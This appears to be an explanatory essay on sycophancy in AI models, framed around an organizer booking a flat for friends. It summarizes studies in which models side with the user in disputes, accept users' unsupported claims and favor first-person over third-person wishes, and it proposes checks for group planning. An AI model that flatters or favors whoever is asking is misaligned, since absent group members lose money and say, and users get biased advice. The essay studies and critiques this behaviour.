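The score has other weaknesses. A lenient model that hardly ever calls anyone an asshole will clear both writers without favoring either. *Measuring Moral Sycophancy Is Harder Than It Looks* (Wang, 2026) found that 52% of the retold posts had lost important details. Using only the faithful retellings lowered the measured rate by 13 percentage points, though it remained substantial. Changes to the prompt also had more effect when the model was already unsure, which fits a real tendency to side with the narrator in close cases. The project lasted only five weeks, but its criticism of the data seems right.

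Missing details are a flaw in a measurement of sycophancy but a normal part of the problem in a group booking. If Ana's message leaves out Chloe's limit, the assistant is in the same position as a model reading a retold post without the detail that made the other person's behavior reasonable.

ELEPHANT also tested how models respond to doubtful claims that users make in passing. The researchers collected 3,777 statements from an advice forum, such as a user's belief that their partner doesn't care about them. Models accepted the assumption in 86% of cases. Many of these statements are one person's account of what someone else thinks or feels, so this is perhaps the closest ELEPHANT comes to testing a reported preference like "Ben is easy". However, the statements came without context, and a model that accepts a premise in conversation might not spend someone's money based on it.

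That figure also depends on GPT-4o's judgment of what counts as going along. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* checked GPT-4o's judgments against people's on a related task. Of 100 replies to writers whom readers had found at fault, GPT-4o marked 53 as accepting the writer's framing, while the two human annotators marked 31 and 36. ELEPHANT's own check found much better agreement between GPT-4o and people. The paired verdicts avoid this problem because a computer can count them.

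The same paper repeated the paired verdicts on more recent models in May 2026, with 1,000 of the pairs. It compared the programming interface, which most researchers use, with the ordinary chat app, which Ana would use. These are the percentages of pairs in which each model cleared both sides:

| Model | Programming interface | Chat app |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 20.4 | 44.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.1 | 38.3 |
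| Gemini 3 Flash | 11.1 | 20.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 82.3 | 43.0 |

On the programming interface, the first three look much like their predecessors in ELEPHANT, so there is no clear sign of progress. In the app, all three cleared both sides far more often, while DeepSeek did so much less often. Apps add their own instructions and settings, but the researchers couldn't tell which made the difference. Results for apps also go out of date quickly. OpenAI replaced GPT-5.3 as ChatGPT's default model while the researchers were still collecting answers.

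### Less willing to make amends

Three experiments with 2,405 participants in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) suggest that an organizer would not notice a biased answer and correct for it, which makes the bias more damaging. In the first two, people imagined being in a conflict in which Reddit readers had judged them to be wrong, then read a reply that either took their side or agreed with the readers. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with an AI model that the researchers had set up to be sycophantic or not.

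| Experiment | Felt more in the right by | Less willing to make amends by |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Imagined conflict, warm or neutral tone | 62% | 28% |
| Imagined conflict, reply labeled as human or AI | 43% | 21% |
| Real conflict, live chat | 25% | 10% |

Making amends meant apologizing, doing something to improve the situation or changing one's own behavior. The tone of the reply made no significant difference, and neither did telling people whether it came from a person or an AI system. The effect was stronger among people who thought the adviser was objective.

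The live chat deserves the most attention because the conflicts were real, but it also produced the smallest effects. Even there, Cheng and colleagues measured what people said they were willing to do, not whether they later apologized. They also compared a model that took people's side with one that didn't, so some of the gap may come from the second model making people more willing to apologize rather than the first making them less willing.

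For a group, the danger comes after the booking. Suppose Chloe writes that 163.75 euros is too much, and Ana asks the assistant whether she did anything wrong. The assistant replies that Ana put in hours of work and that Chloe could have spoken up. Both points are fair, but they may make Ana less inclined to look for a cheaper flat. She also has little reason to suspect the answer, since participants trusted the sycophantic models more and were more willing to use them again.

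In an earlier version of the paper with the same title, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) reported an exploratory analysis in which the sycophantic model was significantly less likely to mention the other person or consider their point of view. If the same is true of planning, an assistant could be unfair to Chloe just by keeping the conversation on what Ana would enjoy, even if it never preferred Ana's wish to hers.

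### "I believe" and "they believe"

Experiments on factual questions can isolate the effect of the speaker more cleanly because researchers can attribute the same false claim to different people. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *When Truth Is Overridden*, gave seven small open models multiple-choice exam questions with a wrong answer attached. When the user wrote "I believe the right answer is" followed by that answer, the models agreed an average of 63.7% of the time, with a range of 46.6% to 95.1%. The models agreed less often when the prompt used "They believe" instead.

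Users who claimed to be professors got about as much agreement as those who claimed to be beginners. This suggests the models weren't judging how likely the speaker was to know the answer, so their extra agreement with first-person claims looks like favoritism toward the user. Wang, Li and colleagues also found that first-person claims changed the models' internal calculations more than third-person claims did, especially in the final layers.

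Ana states her own wish in the first person ("I'd like") and Chloe's in the third person ("she'd like"). If the effect carried over from beliefs to wishes, the assistant would give Ana's wish more weight simply because of the pronoun.

More recent models behave differently. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad tested two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and two of Anthropic's Claude models, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5, in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (October 2026). They chose questions that the models had answered correctly, then added a claim in favor of a plausible wrong answer. The claim came from the user, a neutral third party or a source that sounded reliable, such as an expert or a lookup tool.

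The models followed the reliable sources far more often than they followed the user. When the user and a reliable source backed different wrong answers, models that changed their answer sided with the source more often than with the user. They also followed a source more often as its stated accuracy rose. It made little difference whether the user or only a private grader would see the answer, so the models don't seem to have been agreeing to please someone who was watching.

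Shapira and colleagues conclude that this kind of sycophancy is largely a side effect of models' useful tendency to revise their answers when they receive new information. To test this, they removed 1,000 weights that supported sycophancy from the several billion in each of two small models. The models then deferred less to users, but they also became less responsive to reliable sources, even when the source was right. Among the four larger models, those that deferred less to users also deferred less to reliable sources. On a mix of questions the models had first answered correctly and questions they had first answered incorrectly, Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time and a reliable source's suggestion 27% of the time, compared with 78% and 98% for Sonnet 5.

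Even so, the models followed an unsupported claim slightly more often when it came from the user than from a neutral third party. According to Yang, Zehr and colleagues, Atwell and colleagues argue that sycophancy goes beyond rational updating, using a Bayesian framework that compares a model's change of mind with the change that the evidence justifies. That argument is compatible with the updating explanation if a model treats what its user says as evidence but gives it too much weight, which is roughly how Shapira and colleagues themselves describe the problem.

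The updating account raises a different worry about the booking. An assistant knows something about rivers and exam questions from its training, but it has no prior knowledge of what Chloe can pay. If it treats Ana's message as information, it has nothing to weigh "Chloe's fine with 160" against and will probably just accept it.

Shapira and colleagues found that most models gave a user's report of a lookup tool's answer nearly as much weight as an answer received directly from the tool. Models may similarly treat an organizer's message that "Chloe said 160 is fine" almost as if Chloe had typed it, which would make them more likely to favor the organizer.

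### From bets to budgets

A bet has a right answer, so a model can favor a user who is wrong only by saying something false, which it is less likely to do when it knows the facts. Chloe has no similar protection, because a flat at 160 euros is as reasonable a suggestion as one at 145. Favoritism could therefore be stronger in a group plan than in a bet. It could also be weaker, because an assistant given four prices may simply average them.

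The quarrels also differ from Ana's request because someone who asks whether they behaved badly wants reassurance, and a model that clears them protects their self-image. Ana is asking for a flat and won't feel insulted if the assistant suggests one at 140 euros, so there is less to gain from flattering her. Assistants that are too kind in a quarrel may still be even-handed about prices.

Planning a group's trip also has no direct equivalent of a wrong answer. A model that agrees with a false claim has made a mistake, but a model that moves the price toward Ana's wish may only be doing its job, since she is one of the four travelers and gives the instructions. Whether it has gone too far depends on what it would have done if Ben had given the instructions. These experiments can't show that, because none of them keeps a group's wishes fixed while changing which member instructs the assistant.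 The 60 disputes that Christian and Mazor wrote up from both sides come close, but they involve a verdict between two parties rather than a price for four travelers.

The bets would be easy to adapt. An experimenter could list the four preferred prices and offer two flats, at 125 and 165 euros, which are equally far from the group's average of 145. Between prompts, the experimenter would change only which price belongs to "me" and the order of the list. If the model chose the more expensive flat more often when "me" was the person who wanted to pay 220, it would be favoring its user. It would also be worth running the test with and without a sentence saying who would find the more expensive flat hard to afford, since the bets suggest that the result can reverse when the prompt shows who would lose out.

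Until someone runs such a test on current models, the safest finding to apply to them is that models readily accept the user's account. Models did this in the quarrels, the passing assumptions and the exam questions, and an assistant can do it without preferring Ana to Chloe. There is much weaker evidence that an assistant would give Ana's wishes more weight when it knows what everyone wants. Some models favored the user over a friend, others favored the friend, and all of those models are out of date.

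### If Ana counts double

The sizes of these effects don't carry over. Gemini, for example, named the user the winner in 56% of bets instead of 50%, but six percentage points can't be converted into euros a night. The following numbers therefore only illustrate how favoritism would combine with inaccurate reports.

Suppose the assistant gives Ana twice the weight of each other member. If her reports are accurate, the price is

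(2 × 220 + 120 + 100 + 140) / 5 = 160 euros.

That is 15 euros above the group's average and 10 above Chloe's limit, which Ana still doesn't know about. Even with accurate reports, the price passes Chloe's limit of 150 euros once Ana counts for only about 1.3 times as much as each of her friends.

Now suppose that her reports also lean a quarter of the way toward her own taste, as in the earlier projection model. The assistant reads 145, 130 and 160 for her friends, and the price becomes

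(2 × 220 + 145 + 130 + 160) / 5 = 175 euros.

If the assistant gives the organizer *w* times the weight of each other member, her effective weight in a group of n people is

(w + (n − 1)k) / (w + n − 1),

where k is again the fraction by which her reports lean toward her own wish. With w = 2, n = 4 and k = 0.25, this comes to 2.75/5, or 0.55. Ana has more than half of the influence on the price, and each of her friends has 0.15.

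| Weight the assistant gives Ana | Price, accurate reports | Price, with projection | Her effective weight, with projection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Half of each friend's | €134.29 | €155.71 | 0.36 |
| Equal | €145.00 | €163.75 | 0.44 |
| Double | €160.00 | €175.00 | 0.55 |

In a swap test where the assistant favored every organizer in the same way, Ana's privilege would be 20 euros a night from the double weight alone, 25 from projection alone and 40 from both. The combined figure is less than the sum because projection acts through Ana's reports, and an assistant that gives more weight to her own price gives less weight to those reports.

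The top row of the table represents an assistant that over-corrects, as Claude and Mistral did in the bets. Even if it gives Ana only half the weight of each friend, she still has more than an equal share of the influence, and the price is still above Chloe's limit. To get back to 145 euros, the assistant would have to ignore Ana's own price and average the three reports. She would then have exactly a quarter of the influence, and it would come entirely from her mistakes about her friends.

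## What members lose by being absent from the conversation

Suppose Ana reports her friends' preferred prices exactly, as 120, 100 and 140 euros, and the assistant gives all four people equal weight. It looks for flats at about 145 euros per person, so neither projection nor favoritism has affected the price. Ana still has an advantage, because the assistant asks her every later question and only she sees what the money would buy.

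### From the first message to the booking

Ana makes several decisions in how she words the request. She asks for a flat in the old town from Friday to Monday, so the assistant compares only flats there for those dates. Ben might have asked whether they could go from Sunday to Wednesday, when the same flats may cost less. Ana likes weekends and didn't think of it, but leaving it out doesn't make her message inaccurate.

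The assistant then asks whether the group would like breakfast included, and whether 145 euros is a firm limit or they could stretch for something special. Ana says yes to breakfast and that they could probably stretch a little. Dev would have asked what was in the breakfast. Neither Ana nor the assistant knows about Chloe's ceiling, so only Chloe could have answered the question about money correctly.

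Next comes the shortlist, with three flats at 145 euros each. If all four friends saw it, they would score the flats like this out of ten:

| Flat | Ana | Ben | Chloe | Dev | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Balcony over the river | 9 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 24 |
| Quiet courtyard | 7 | 9 | 7 | 7 | 30 |
| Large kitchen by the market | 5 | 6 | 8 | 9 | 28 |

Ana couldn't have put these scores in her report, because her friends would form most of these opinions only when they saw the photographs. Ben had no opinion about courtyards until having a courtyard was an option. Dev would have noticed that the large kitchen lets him cook his own food.

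If Ana picks her favorite, the group gets the river flat, which has the lowest total score. If all four saw the list and took the flat with the highest total, they would stay in the courtyard flat. Ana would lose two points, and her friends would gain eight between them.

A swap test also detects this advantage. If every organizer gets the same shortlist and chooses their own favorite, Ana and Ben each have a privilege of 3.33 points, Dev has 2 and Chloe has 1.33. Privilege can't be negative here, because nobody else's pick from the same list can suit the organizer better than their own.

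A longer list increases the advantage. Suppose the friends' tastes are unrelated and each score is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. A person who picks their favorite of *m* flats can then expect a score of m/(m + 1), while everyone else can expect 1/2. The chooser's expected score is 0.75 with three flats and 0.9 with nine. Friends usually have some tastes in common, so the real gap is probably smaller. The experiments on shared choices also found that many people pass over their own favorite when they choose for others. But Ana can't give up the river for Ben's sake unless she knows he would love the courtyard.

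When Ana rejects a flat, the assistant uses her reasons to decide what to look for next. If she turns down the courtyard flat as too dark and the one by the market as too noisy, it will search for brighter flats on quieter streets. Ben isn't there to say that he'll be out all day and doesn't care about the light. The assistant stops suggesting flats like the one he would have liked best, and he never finds out that it existed.

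Then the assistant suggests switching to a river flat with a big terrace for 155 euros. Ana was willing to pay 220 and has already said that the group could stretch, so another ten euros seems trivial to her. But the increase takes the price past Chloe's limit, and Chloe could have stopped it by writing "sorry, I can't". Ana also writes last in every round, which may help her if assistants favor the claim they read last, as the models in the bet experiment did.

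Finally, Ana may ask her friends to approve the flat before she pays. This is a safeguard, but a yes-or-no question gives them much less influence than joining the search. *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) analyzes a similar situation in local government, where a "setter" proposes a budget and residents can only approve or reject it. How much the setter can get depends on what happens if the residents reject it.

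Suppose the friends will stay in a 60-euro hostel if they reject Ana's flat, and that three votes out of four are enough to approve it. As before, each friend minds a euro below their preferred price as much as a euro above it. The hostel is 60 euros below Ben's preferred price, so he will accept any flat up to 60 euros above it, which is 180 euros. By the same reasoning, Dev will accept up to 220 and Chloe up to 140. Ana can therefore get a flat at just under 180 euros approved with her own vote and Ben's and Dev's, although all three of her friends would prefer one at 145.

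If the fallback is a decent guesthouse at 100 euros, the most Ana can get is 140, because Ben won't accept more. If each friend has a veto, she can't go above 140 even when the fallback is the hostel. So the quality of the fallback matters a lot, and the others learn what it is from Ana, who spent a week searching alone.

Romer and Rosenthal left out uncertainty about what voters want, but Ana doesn't know her friends' limits, so she could easily ask for less than she could get, or for too much. Chloe can still mention her ceiling, but she would now be turning down a particular flat that her friends may already like.

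### Control over the options

Whoever decides which options a group considers, and in what order, can change the result without changing anyone's mind. Suppose Ben, Chloe and Dev vote on a restaurant. Ben ranks fish first, then tapas, then pizza. Chloe ranks tapas first, then pizza, then fish. Dev ranks pizza first, then fish, then tapas. Two prefer fish to tapas, two prefer tapas to pizza, and two prefer pizza to fish, so no restaurant beats both of the others.

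If Ana runs the vote and wants fish, she can first ask the group to choose between tapas and pizza. Tapas wins that vote, then loses to fish in the second. If she wants pizza, she can start with tapas against fish. Any of the three restaurants can win if she holds it back until the second vote.

Levine and Plott's *Agenda Influence and its Implications* describes an attempt in the 1970s to steer a real group's decision through its agenda. Levine's flying club had to choose a new fleet of aircraft, and there were too many possible combinations for the members to compare all at once. Levine helped plan the meeting, and he and Plott used what they knew of the members' preferences to split the decision into a series of votes, each ruling out some fleets. They designed the series to end at the fleet they wanted, and the club chose it.

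A single meeting has no comparison group, so the club might have chosen that fleet anyway. Plott and Levine (1978) followed up with laboratory committees in *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions*. They set each participant's preferences by paying an amount that depended on which option the committee picked. They used different agendas to steer committees toward different options, and mostly succeeded.

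Their model assumed that people don't look ahead. When a vote splits the options into two sets, some people choose the set that contains their favorite, some avoid the set that contains their least favorite, and others choose the set that looks better on average. An agenda designer who knows roughly how many people follow each rule can predict the result. People who know each other's preferences and plan several votes ahead should be harder to steer.

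An organizer can split up a decision in the same way without meaning to. If the assistant asks whether the group would rather have a river view or a second bathroom, Ana's answer rules out flats that nobody has looked at. Because the assistant wrote the question, it influences which options remain, as well as Ana.

The club differs from Ana's group because its members voted. They were at the meeting, could object to the procedure and cast all the votes, and the agenda affected the result through the way those votes combined. Ana's friends cast no votes while she is searching, so she can choose the river flat herself without a cleverly ordered agenda.

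The comparison with Levine and Plott is closer if Ana posts a shortlist and asks the group to vote. Suppose she posts the river flat and a basement that everybody scores at three. The river flat wins by four votes to none, although both flats she left out have higher totals. Anyone reading the group chat would think the friends all agreed. Levine and Plott set out to get the fleet they wanted, whereas Ana may have dropped the other two flats because they looked dull to her. Ben misses out on the courtyard whether or not she meant to steer the vote.

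### Agreements at an absent party's expense

Negotiators often look for agreements in which each side gives up something it cares about less for something it cares about more. Researchers call finding these joint gains "integration." In 1997, Gillespie and Bazerman pointed out that some of the gains come at the expense of people who aren't part of the negotiation, which they called "parasitic integration."

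This could easily happen with the flat. Suppose the owner offers Ana a free late checkout if she pays the whole amount now and gives up the right to a refund. Ana gets more time on the last morning and the owner gets a certain booking, but Chloe loses the chance to drop out cheaply.

The best-known examples come from the drug industry. According to the Program on Negotiation's *Dealmaking*, Merck sold two slow-selling cancer drugs to a smaller company, Ovation, and kept making them under contract. Ovation then raised the prices at least tenfold. Both companies profited, and Merck avoided the bad publicity of raising the prices itself.

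*Pay-for-Monopoly?* (Rafiq and Bazerman, 2019) describes settlements in which the maker of a branded drug pays a competitor to delay a cheaper generic version. In the first such case, Schering-Plough paid Upsher-Smith $60 million for five unrelated products, and Upsher-Smith agreed to keep its generic off the market for most of the patent's remaining life. The US Federal Trade Commission estimated in 2010 that these deals cost consumers $3.5 billion a year. Some economists defend them, arguing that a settlement can bring the generic to market sooner than a trial would. Rafiq and Bazerman accept that this could happen but think it unlikely.

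Those companies made money by ignoring outsiders, but Ana has nothing against Chloe, so a more relevant question is whether people neglect absent parties even when they would lose nothing by helping them. *Thinking Beyond the Bargaining Table* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested this in four experiments with 458 students in Germany.

In the second experiment, 31 pairs met face to face and played managers of trading posts who had to agree on deliveries of eight goods. Their agreement also affected four outside parties, who appeared only as columns in a table of points. On four of the goods, sensible trade-offs could raise the pair's joint total. On the other four, trade-offs could raise the outsiders' total without lowering the pair's. The negotiators could see the outsiders' points but had to discover each other's priorities by talking, so helping the outsiders should have been easier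 than raising their own joint total.

The pairs still did better for themselves than for the outsiders. Both totals could range from 2,400 to 3,040 points, and the pairs averaged 2,836 for themselves and 2,741 for the outsiders, or about 68% and 53% of the possible gain. Zhang and colleagues call this the proximity effect.

The third experiment varied whether the outsiders gained or lost when the negotiators did well. The proximity effect remained only when the two groups' interests conflicted. If something similar happens in group bookings, Dev risks little by being absent on questions where he and Ana want the same thing, and Chloe risks the most on price.

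In the fourth experiment, some participants first answered four questions about their future dealings with the outsiders. This raised the outsiders' average total from 1,814 to 1,921 points without reducing the negotiators' own, so the gap narrowed but didn't close. The questions also reminded people that the outsiders might affect them later, so the improvement may have come partly from self-interest.

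Ana would presumably take more care over her friends than these students took over columns in a table. Her assistant, unlike a negotiating partner, also has no points of its own to collect. But the students had complete information about the absent parties and could help them without giving anything up, whereas Ana knows little about what Chloe can afford and would have to give up the terrace to help her.

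### What the assistant remembers about Ana

Many assistants keep notes from earlier conversations. Ana's may have noted that she likes natural light, walks everywhere and usually pays about 220 euros a night. It has no such notes on Ben, Chloe or Dev, even if they have told their own assistants just as much.

One danger is that the assistant fills gaps in the request from the organizer's profile. Suppose Ana reports Chloe's and Dev's prices correctly and passes on Ben's "I don't mind". If the assistant fills in Ben's price from the only spending habits it has on file, which are Ana's, it averages 220, 220, 100 and 140 and looks for a flat at 170 euros. This moves the price toward Ana's taste even though she didn't project her preferences onto the others. No published study seems to have tested whether assistants do this in group bookings.

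*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a profile of the user makes an assistant more agreeable. The researchers had 38 American students use a chatbot for two weeks, averaging 90 queries each, and condensed each student's conversations into a memory profile. They then gave five models ten requests for personal advice, based on conflicts in which Reddit readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong, and counted the replies that didn't suggest the user had done anything wrong.

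| Model | No context | Change with memory profile | Change with full conversations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +45 points | +12 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +33 points | +2 points |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +16 points | +4 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | not significant | +25 points |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | not significant | not significant |

For three of the models, a short profile of the user raised agreement much more than the conversations it came from. The profile came with an instruction to personalize the reply, which Jain and colleagues suggest may have mattered more than the information about the user. Conversations that had nothing to do with the user also raised agreement, by 15 points for Llama 4 Scout and 9 for Gemini, so information about the user doesn't account for all of the increase. The researchers built the profiles themselves, and commercial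 memory features may work differently.

In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) ran a stricter test on 14 models, several of them newer. They wrote 3,298 messages for invented users and counted a reply as inappropriate agreement only when it failed to challenge a claim that needed correction. When a one-paragraph profile of the user came directly before the message, the rate of inappropriate agreement rose by an average of 6.97 percentage points. It rose for every model, from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini.

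Using a different user's profile made little difference, so the match between the profile and the message seems to matter. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also found that the profile added less when a long conversation separated it from the message. It added 3.87 points when the conversation was about science and mathematics, and 1.82 when it was the user's own. A profile may therefore have the most influence at the start of a new chat, when Ana frames her request.

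The two estimates differ greatly, which isn't surprising given the different models, questions and definitions. Both measure agreement with the user, not each member's share of a joint outcome. An assistant could fill every gap with Ana's habits without ever flattering her, or weigh four prices equally even if it tells her more often that she is right. Her profile will always match her wishes better than her friends', which might tilt the choice toward her, but that is a guess.

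A swap test could show whether Ana's profile adds to her advantage. Each friend should organize the trip from their own account, once with the assistant's memory on and once with it off. New accounts would not work because they have no history. If Ana's privilege is larger with the memory on, her profile is adding to it.

### When absence helps

Many people are glad to leave the planning to a friend, as the John Lewis survey suggested. If Ben scores the river flat at five and would have scored the courtyard at nine, he may still accept the four-point loss to keep his week free.

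Absence can also protect people from pressure. If Chloe were in the chat when the terrace came up, she would have to refuse it in front of three friends, and she might agree to 155 euros rather than explain why she can't pay. In the event-scheduling app, later voters tended to follow the votes they could already see. If Chloe gives Ana a price privately before the search, the others' choices can't influence it.

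Members' absence can even help the group bargain. If the flat's owner demands an answer within the hour, Ana can truthfully say she has to check with the others. Being absent also means Dev doesn't have to share his medical details with an assistant he didn't choose.

These are good reasons to stay out of most of the conversation, but weaker reasons to stay out of all of it. Ben could skip the week of searching and still look at three sets of photographs. Chloe's absence protects her from pressure to spend more, but it protects her budget only if somebody in the conversation knows her limit. Dev can keep his diagnosis private by asking for a nut-free breakfast without saying why. Each would need to send only a message or two, as long as someone asks them before Ana pays.

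## What to check when only the organizer can be asked

Ana's assistant usually can't contact Chloe or Dev. It can still ask Ana better questions, separate what she heard from what she guessed, and test its own recommendation before booking. Of the checks below, 1 to 4 come before the search, 5 and 6 apply to a shortlist, and 7 comes just before payment. An assistant could run them unprompted, or Ana could run them herself.

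| Check | Error it catches | Evidence | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Who is coming, and who pays? | A plan or price for the wrong people | Untested, though booking agents ask part of it | One question, usually easy |
| 2. What can each person not accept? | Missing limits, or limits treated as tastes | Indirect: good travel agents do it | A message to each friend |
| 3. Did Ana hear, remember or guess each wish, and when? | Guesses and old answers that look like facts | Indirect: models react to stated confidence | A few words per friend |
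| 4. Do the reports all match Ana's own taste? | Heavy projection | Untested | Almost nothing, but some false alarms |
| 5. Does the recommendation survive rewording? | Favoritism toward the user, and effects of order | Tested on disputes, not on group plans | Several extra runs |
| 6. What does each option give each person? | One person's loss hidden in an average | Indirect: one restaurant test | A longer reply |
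| 7. What is still unknown? | Assumptions nobody noticed | Untested | A few lines to read |

"Untested" means no published experiment seems to have tried the check on a group plan or anything close to one. Nobody seems to have tested the whole procedure either.

### Before the search

What every later figure means depends on how many people are traveling and who is paying. If Ana is paying for everyone, Chloe's 150-euro limit no longer matters. Booking agents already ask for some of this information. *τ-Emotion-Bench* (2026), a test of how AI agents cope with users' emotions, includes a written policy for a simulated travel agency that requires the agent to collect every traveler's name and date of birth, list the booking details and get an explicit yes from the user before booking. But only Ana gives that yes, and names and dates of birth don't show who will pay.

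The assistant should ask about hard requirements separately from preferences. If it asks what everyone would like, Ana will probably say that Chloe would rather keep it cheap, and the assistant may average that with the others' preferences. If it asks whether there is a price at which someone couldn't come, Ana either gives a number or notices that she doesn't have one. Good travel agents ask this kind of follow-up question, and Sun and colleagues recommend that planning tools keep constraints and preferences visible and editable throughout. The assistant could show Ana two short lists at the top of the chat, one of limits and one of preferences, with a blank beside the name of anyone she hasn't asked.

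Models may not ask such specific questions by default. According to *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026), models without an explicit signal for reducing uncertainty favor generic, safe questions that yield little information. For example, if the assistant asks Ana "Anything else I should know?", she might well reply that a balcony would be nice.

Each report should also come with a source and a rough date. "Chloe texted me 100 euros last week" deserves more trust than "Dev paid about 140 last year", and both deserve more than "I'm guessing Ben would pay 145". Dates matter because people's tastes change, as they did in the study of couples.

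These labels might make the assistant more careful too. Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein (2026), in *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy*, gave 14 models about 42,000 factual questions along with a right or wrong opinion, which they worded in 21 ways. The models' answers depended heavily on how confidently the user stated the opinion and on its stated source, such as a friend or an article. Opinions the user wasn't very sure of influenced the answers least. So an assistant may rely less on "I'm guessing Ben would pay 160" than on "Ben's fine with 160". This evidence is indirect because the questions were factual. Ana may also misremember a guess as something Ben told her.

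If Ana reports that all three friends want a balcony, breakfast and the old town, as she does, she may be describing her own preferences rather than theirs. An assistant can easily check for this, but it will catch only heavy projection. If Ana moves each friend's price nine-tenths of the way toward her own, she reports 210, 208 and 212 euros, which should look odd. The reports of 145, 130 and 160 euros from the earlier projection example look ordinary. Friends often like the same things, so a close match is a reason to ask where the reports came from, but not to discount them.

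### Two questions for Ana

In an invented exchange, Ana asks an assistant to find a flat for four people for three nights, at around 200 euros each per night, somewhere central and with breakfast if possible. She adds that Ben is easygoing. Before it starts, the assistant asks whether the others have agreed to 200 euros or whether that price might stop someone from coming. It also asks whether anyone has an allergy or an access need that the flat or the breakfast has to suit.

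Ana realizes that the 200 is her own figure. She replies that nobody has agreed to it and that she doesn't know about allergies. The assistant suggests that she check both points with her friends and says it needs only their limits, not their reasons. Ana texts each friend separately. Chloe answers that 150 is the most she can manage, Dev says he can't eat nuts, and Ben says he doesn't mind. The assistant then searches for flats at up to 150 euros, with a breakfast that is safe for Dev or no breakfast.

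Neither question asks Ana to estimate anything. The shorter question "What's the most Chloe could pay?" would have let Ana guess 180, and the assistant would have recorded a limit that Chloe never set. Asking whether the others have agreed makes it easier for Ana to notice that she doesn't know, but she could still reply "yes, all fine" without checking. The assistant would then have learned nothing and might be more confident than before.

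### When a question is worth asking

Every question takes somebody's time, so an assistant shouldn't ask about everything. In decision theory, the value of information is how much better a decision is likely to turn out if one learns something first. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, apply this to AI agents. Let V₀ be the value the agent can expect if it acts on what it knows now, and V₁ the value it can expect if it asks first, averaged over the possible answers. The agent should ask if

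V₁ − V₀ > c,

where c is the cost of the question to the user. An answer that leaves the choice as it was adds nothing. So if the answer has a chance p of changing the choice, and the change avoids an average loss of L, the rule becomes

p · L > c.

Suppose, for illustration, that each of Ana's three friends has a 20% chance of having a hard requirement that Ana hasn't reported. If these chances are independent, the probability that at least one friend has such a requirement is 1 − 0.8³, or 48.8%. This is a weaker reason to ask than it may seem, because many requirements wouldn't affect the booking and Ana won't always find them out. If one in four would rule out the option she has in mind, and asking Ana uncovers such a requirement half the time, the question has a 0.2 × 0.25 × 0.5 = 2.5% chance of preventing a loss for each friend. Across three friends, the expected saving is 0.075 times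 the loss per person.

Suppose asking the question takes three euros' worth of everyone's time. If Ana is ordering pizza and a mistake would waste a 15-euro pizza, asking saves about 1.13 euros on average, so the assistant should order without asking. If she is booking a non-refundable villa at 750 euros per person, asking saves 56.25 euros on average, so the assistant should ask.

Allergies change the calculation for the pizza. Suppose each of the three friends has a 2% chance of a serious allergy that Ana hasn't mentioned, and the order has a 10% chance of setting off any such allergy. If asking again works half the time, it prevents 3 × 0.02 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.003 reactions on average. Asking is then worth three euros if a reaction is worse than losing 1,000 euros, as a serious one surely is. So it makes sense to ask about allergies even for a pizza, but not to send everyone a questionnaire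 about toppings.

Dong and colleagues found that models following the rule ask more questions when the stakes are higher. They had models identify an animal for one point or diagnose a patient for ten, with the same penalty per question. In their worked example, an agent that followed the rule asked eight questions about an alpaca and 13 about the patient. An agent that stopped only once it was 90% confident asked 17 questions about the alpaca, but settled on a wrong diagnosis after nine. In a flight-booking task, GPT-4.1 scored 0.17 for matching the user's tastes if it asked nothing. It scored 0.36 whether it followed the rule, which took about 1.5 questions on average, or always asked four.

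*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar method on household tasks with hidden preferences, such as using non-dairy milk. The method satisfied 56% to 59% of the preferences, compared with 44% for a model trained to ask questions, and it asked about a fifth as many questions as that model. It also beat an assistant that always asked, by around six percentage points. Ordinary reasoning models asked fewer questions as their reasoning effort increased, apparently because they used the extra effort to improve their answers. So Ana can't count on a "think harder" setting to make an assistant ask about Chloe.

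Free cancellation can replace asking Ana only if Chloe sees the booking while Ana can still cancel. With free cancellation, a mistake with the villa might cost only 20 euros' worth of trouble per person. The expected saving from asking would then fall to 1.50 euros, which is less than the question costs. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' method often acted without asking when a simulated user could correct a bad answer with little effort. But that user knew what they wanted and could see that the answer was wrong, whereas Ana can't tell by looking at a villa that Chloe can't afford it.

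These methods also assume that the user knows the answer. In a group booking, "I don't know" is useful too, because the assistant can then work out which friend Ana should ask.

In an experiment reported in *Is That Clear?* (2026), participants who answered clarifying questions felt better understood and were more satisfied. They didn't trust the assistant significantly more or rate its replies as significantly more useful (5.6 compared with 5.4). But they felt less need to double-check the result, which could be a problem here. After two sensible questions about money and allergies, Ana may assume that the assistant has covered everything, including the stairs.

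### Rewording the request

To check for favoritism, Ana can open a new chat with memory switched off and describe the group without using "I" or "me". She might write that Ana would like to pay 220 euros, Ben 120, Chloe 100 with a limit of 150, and Dev 140. Then she can repeat this with the names in another order. If the assistant recommended the river flat when she wrote "I'd like" but recommends the courtyard flat when she writes "Ana would like", it may well have been favoring the person who was asking.

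Christian and Mazor came closest to testing this check, using the 60 two-sided disputes discussed earlier. GPT-4.1 and a small Qwen model both favored the user on average. When the researchers told the models to ignore which side was the user's, the favoritism shrank in GPT-4.1 but remained significant in both models.

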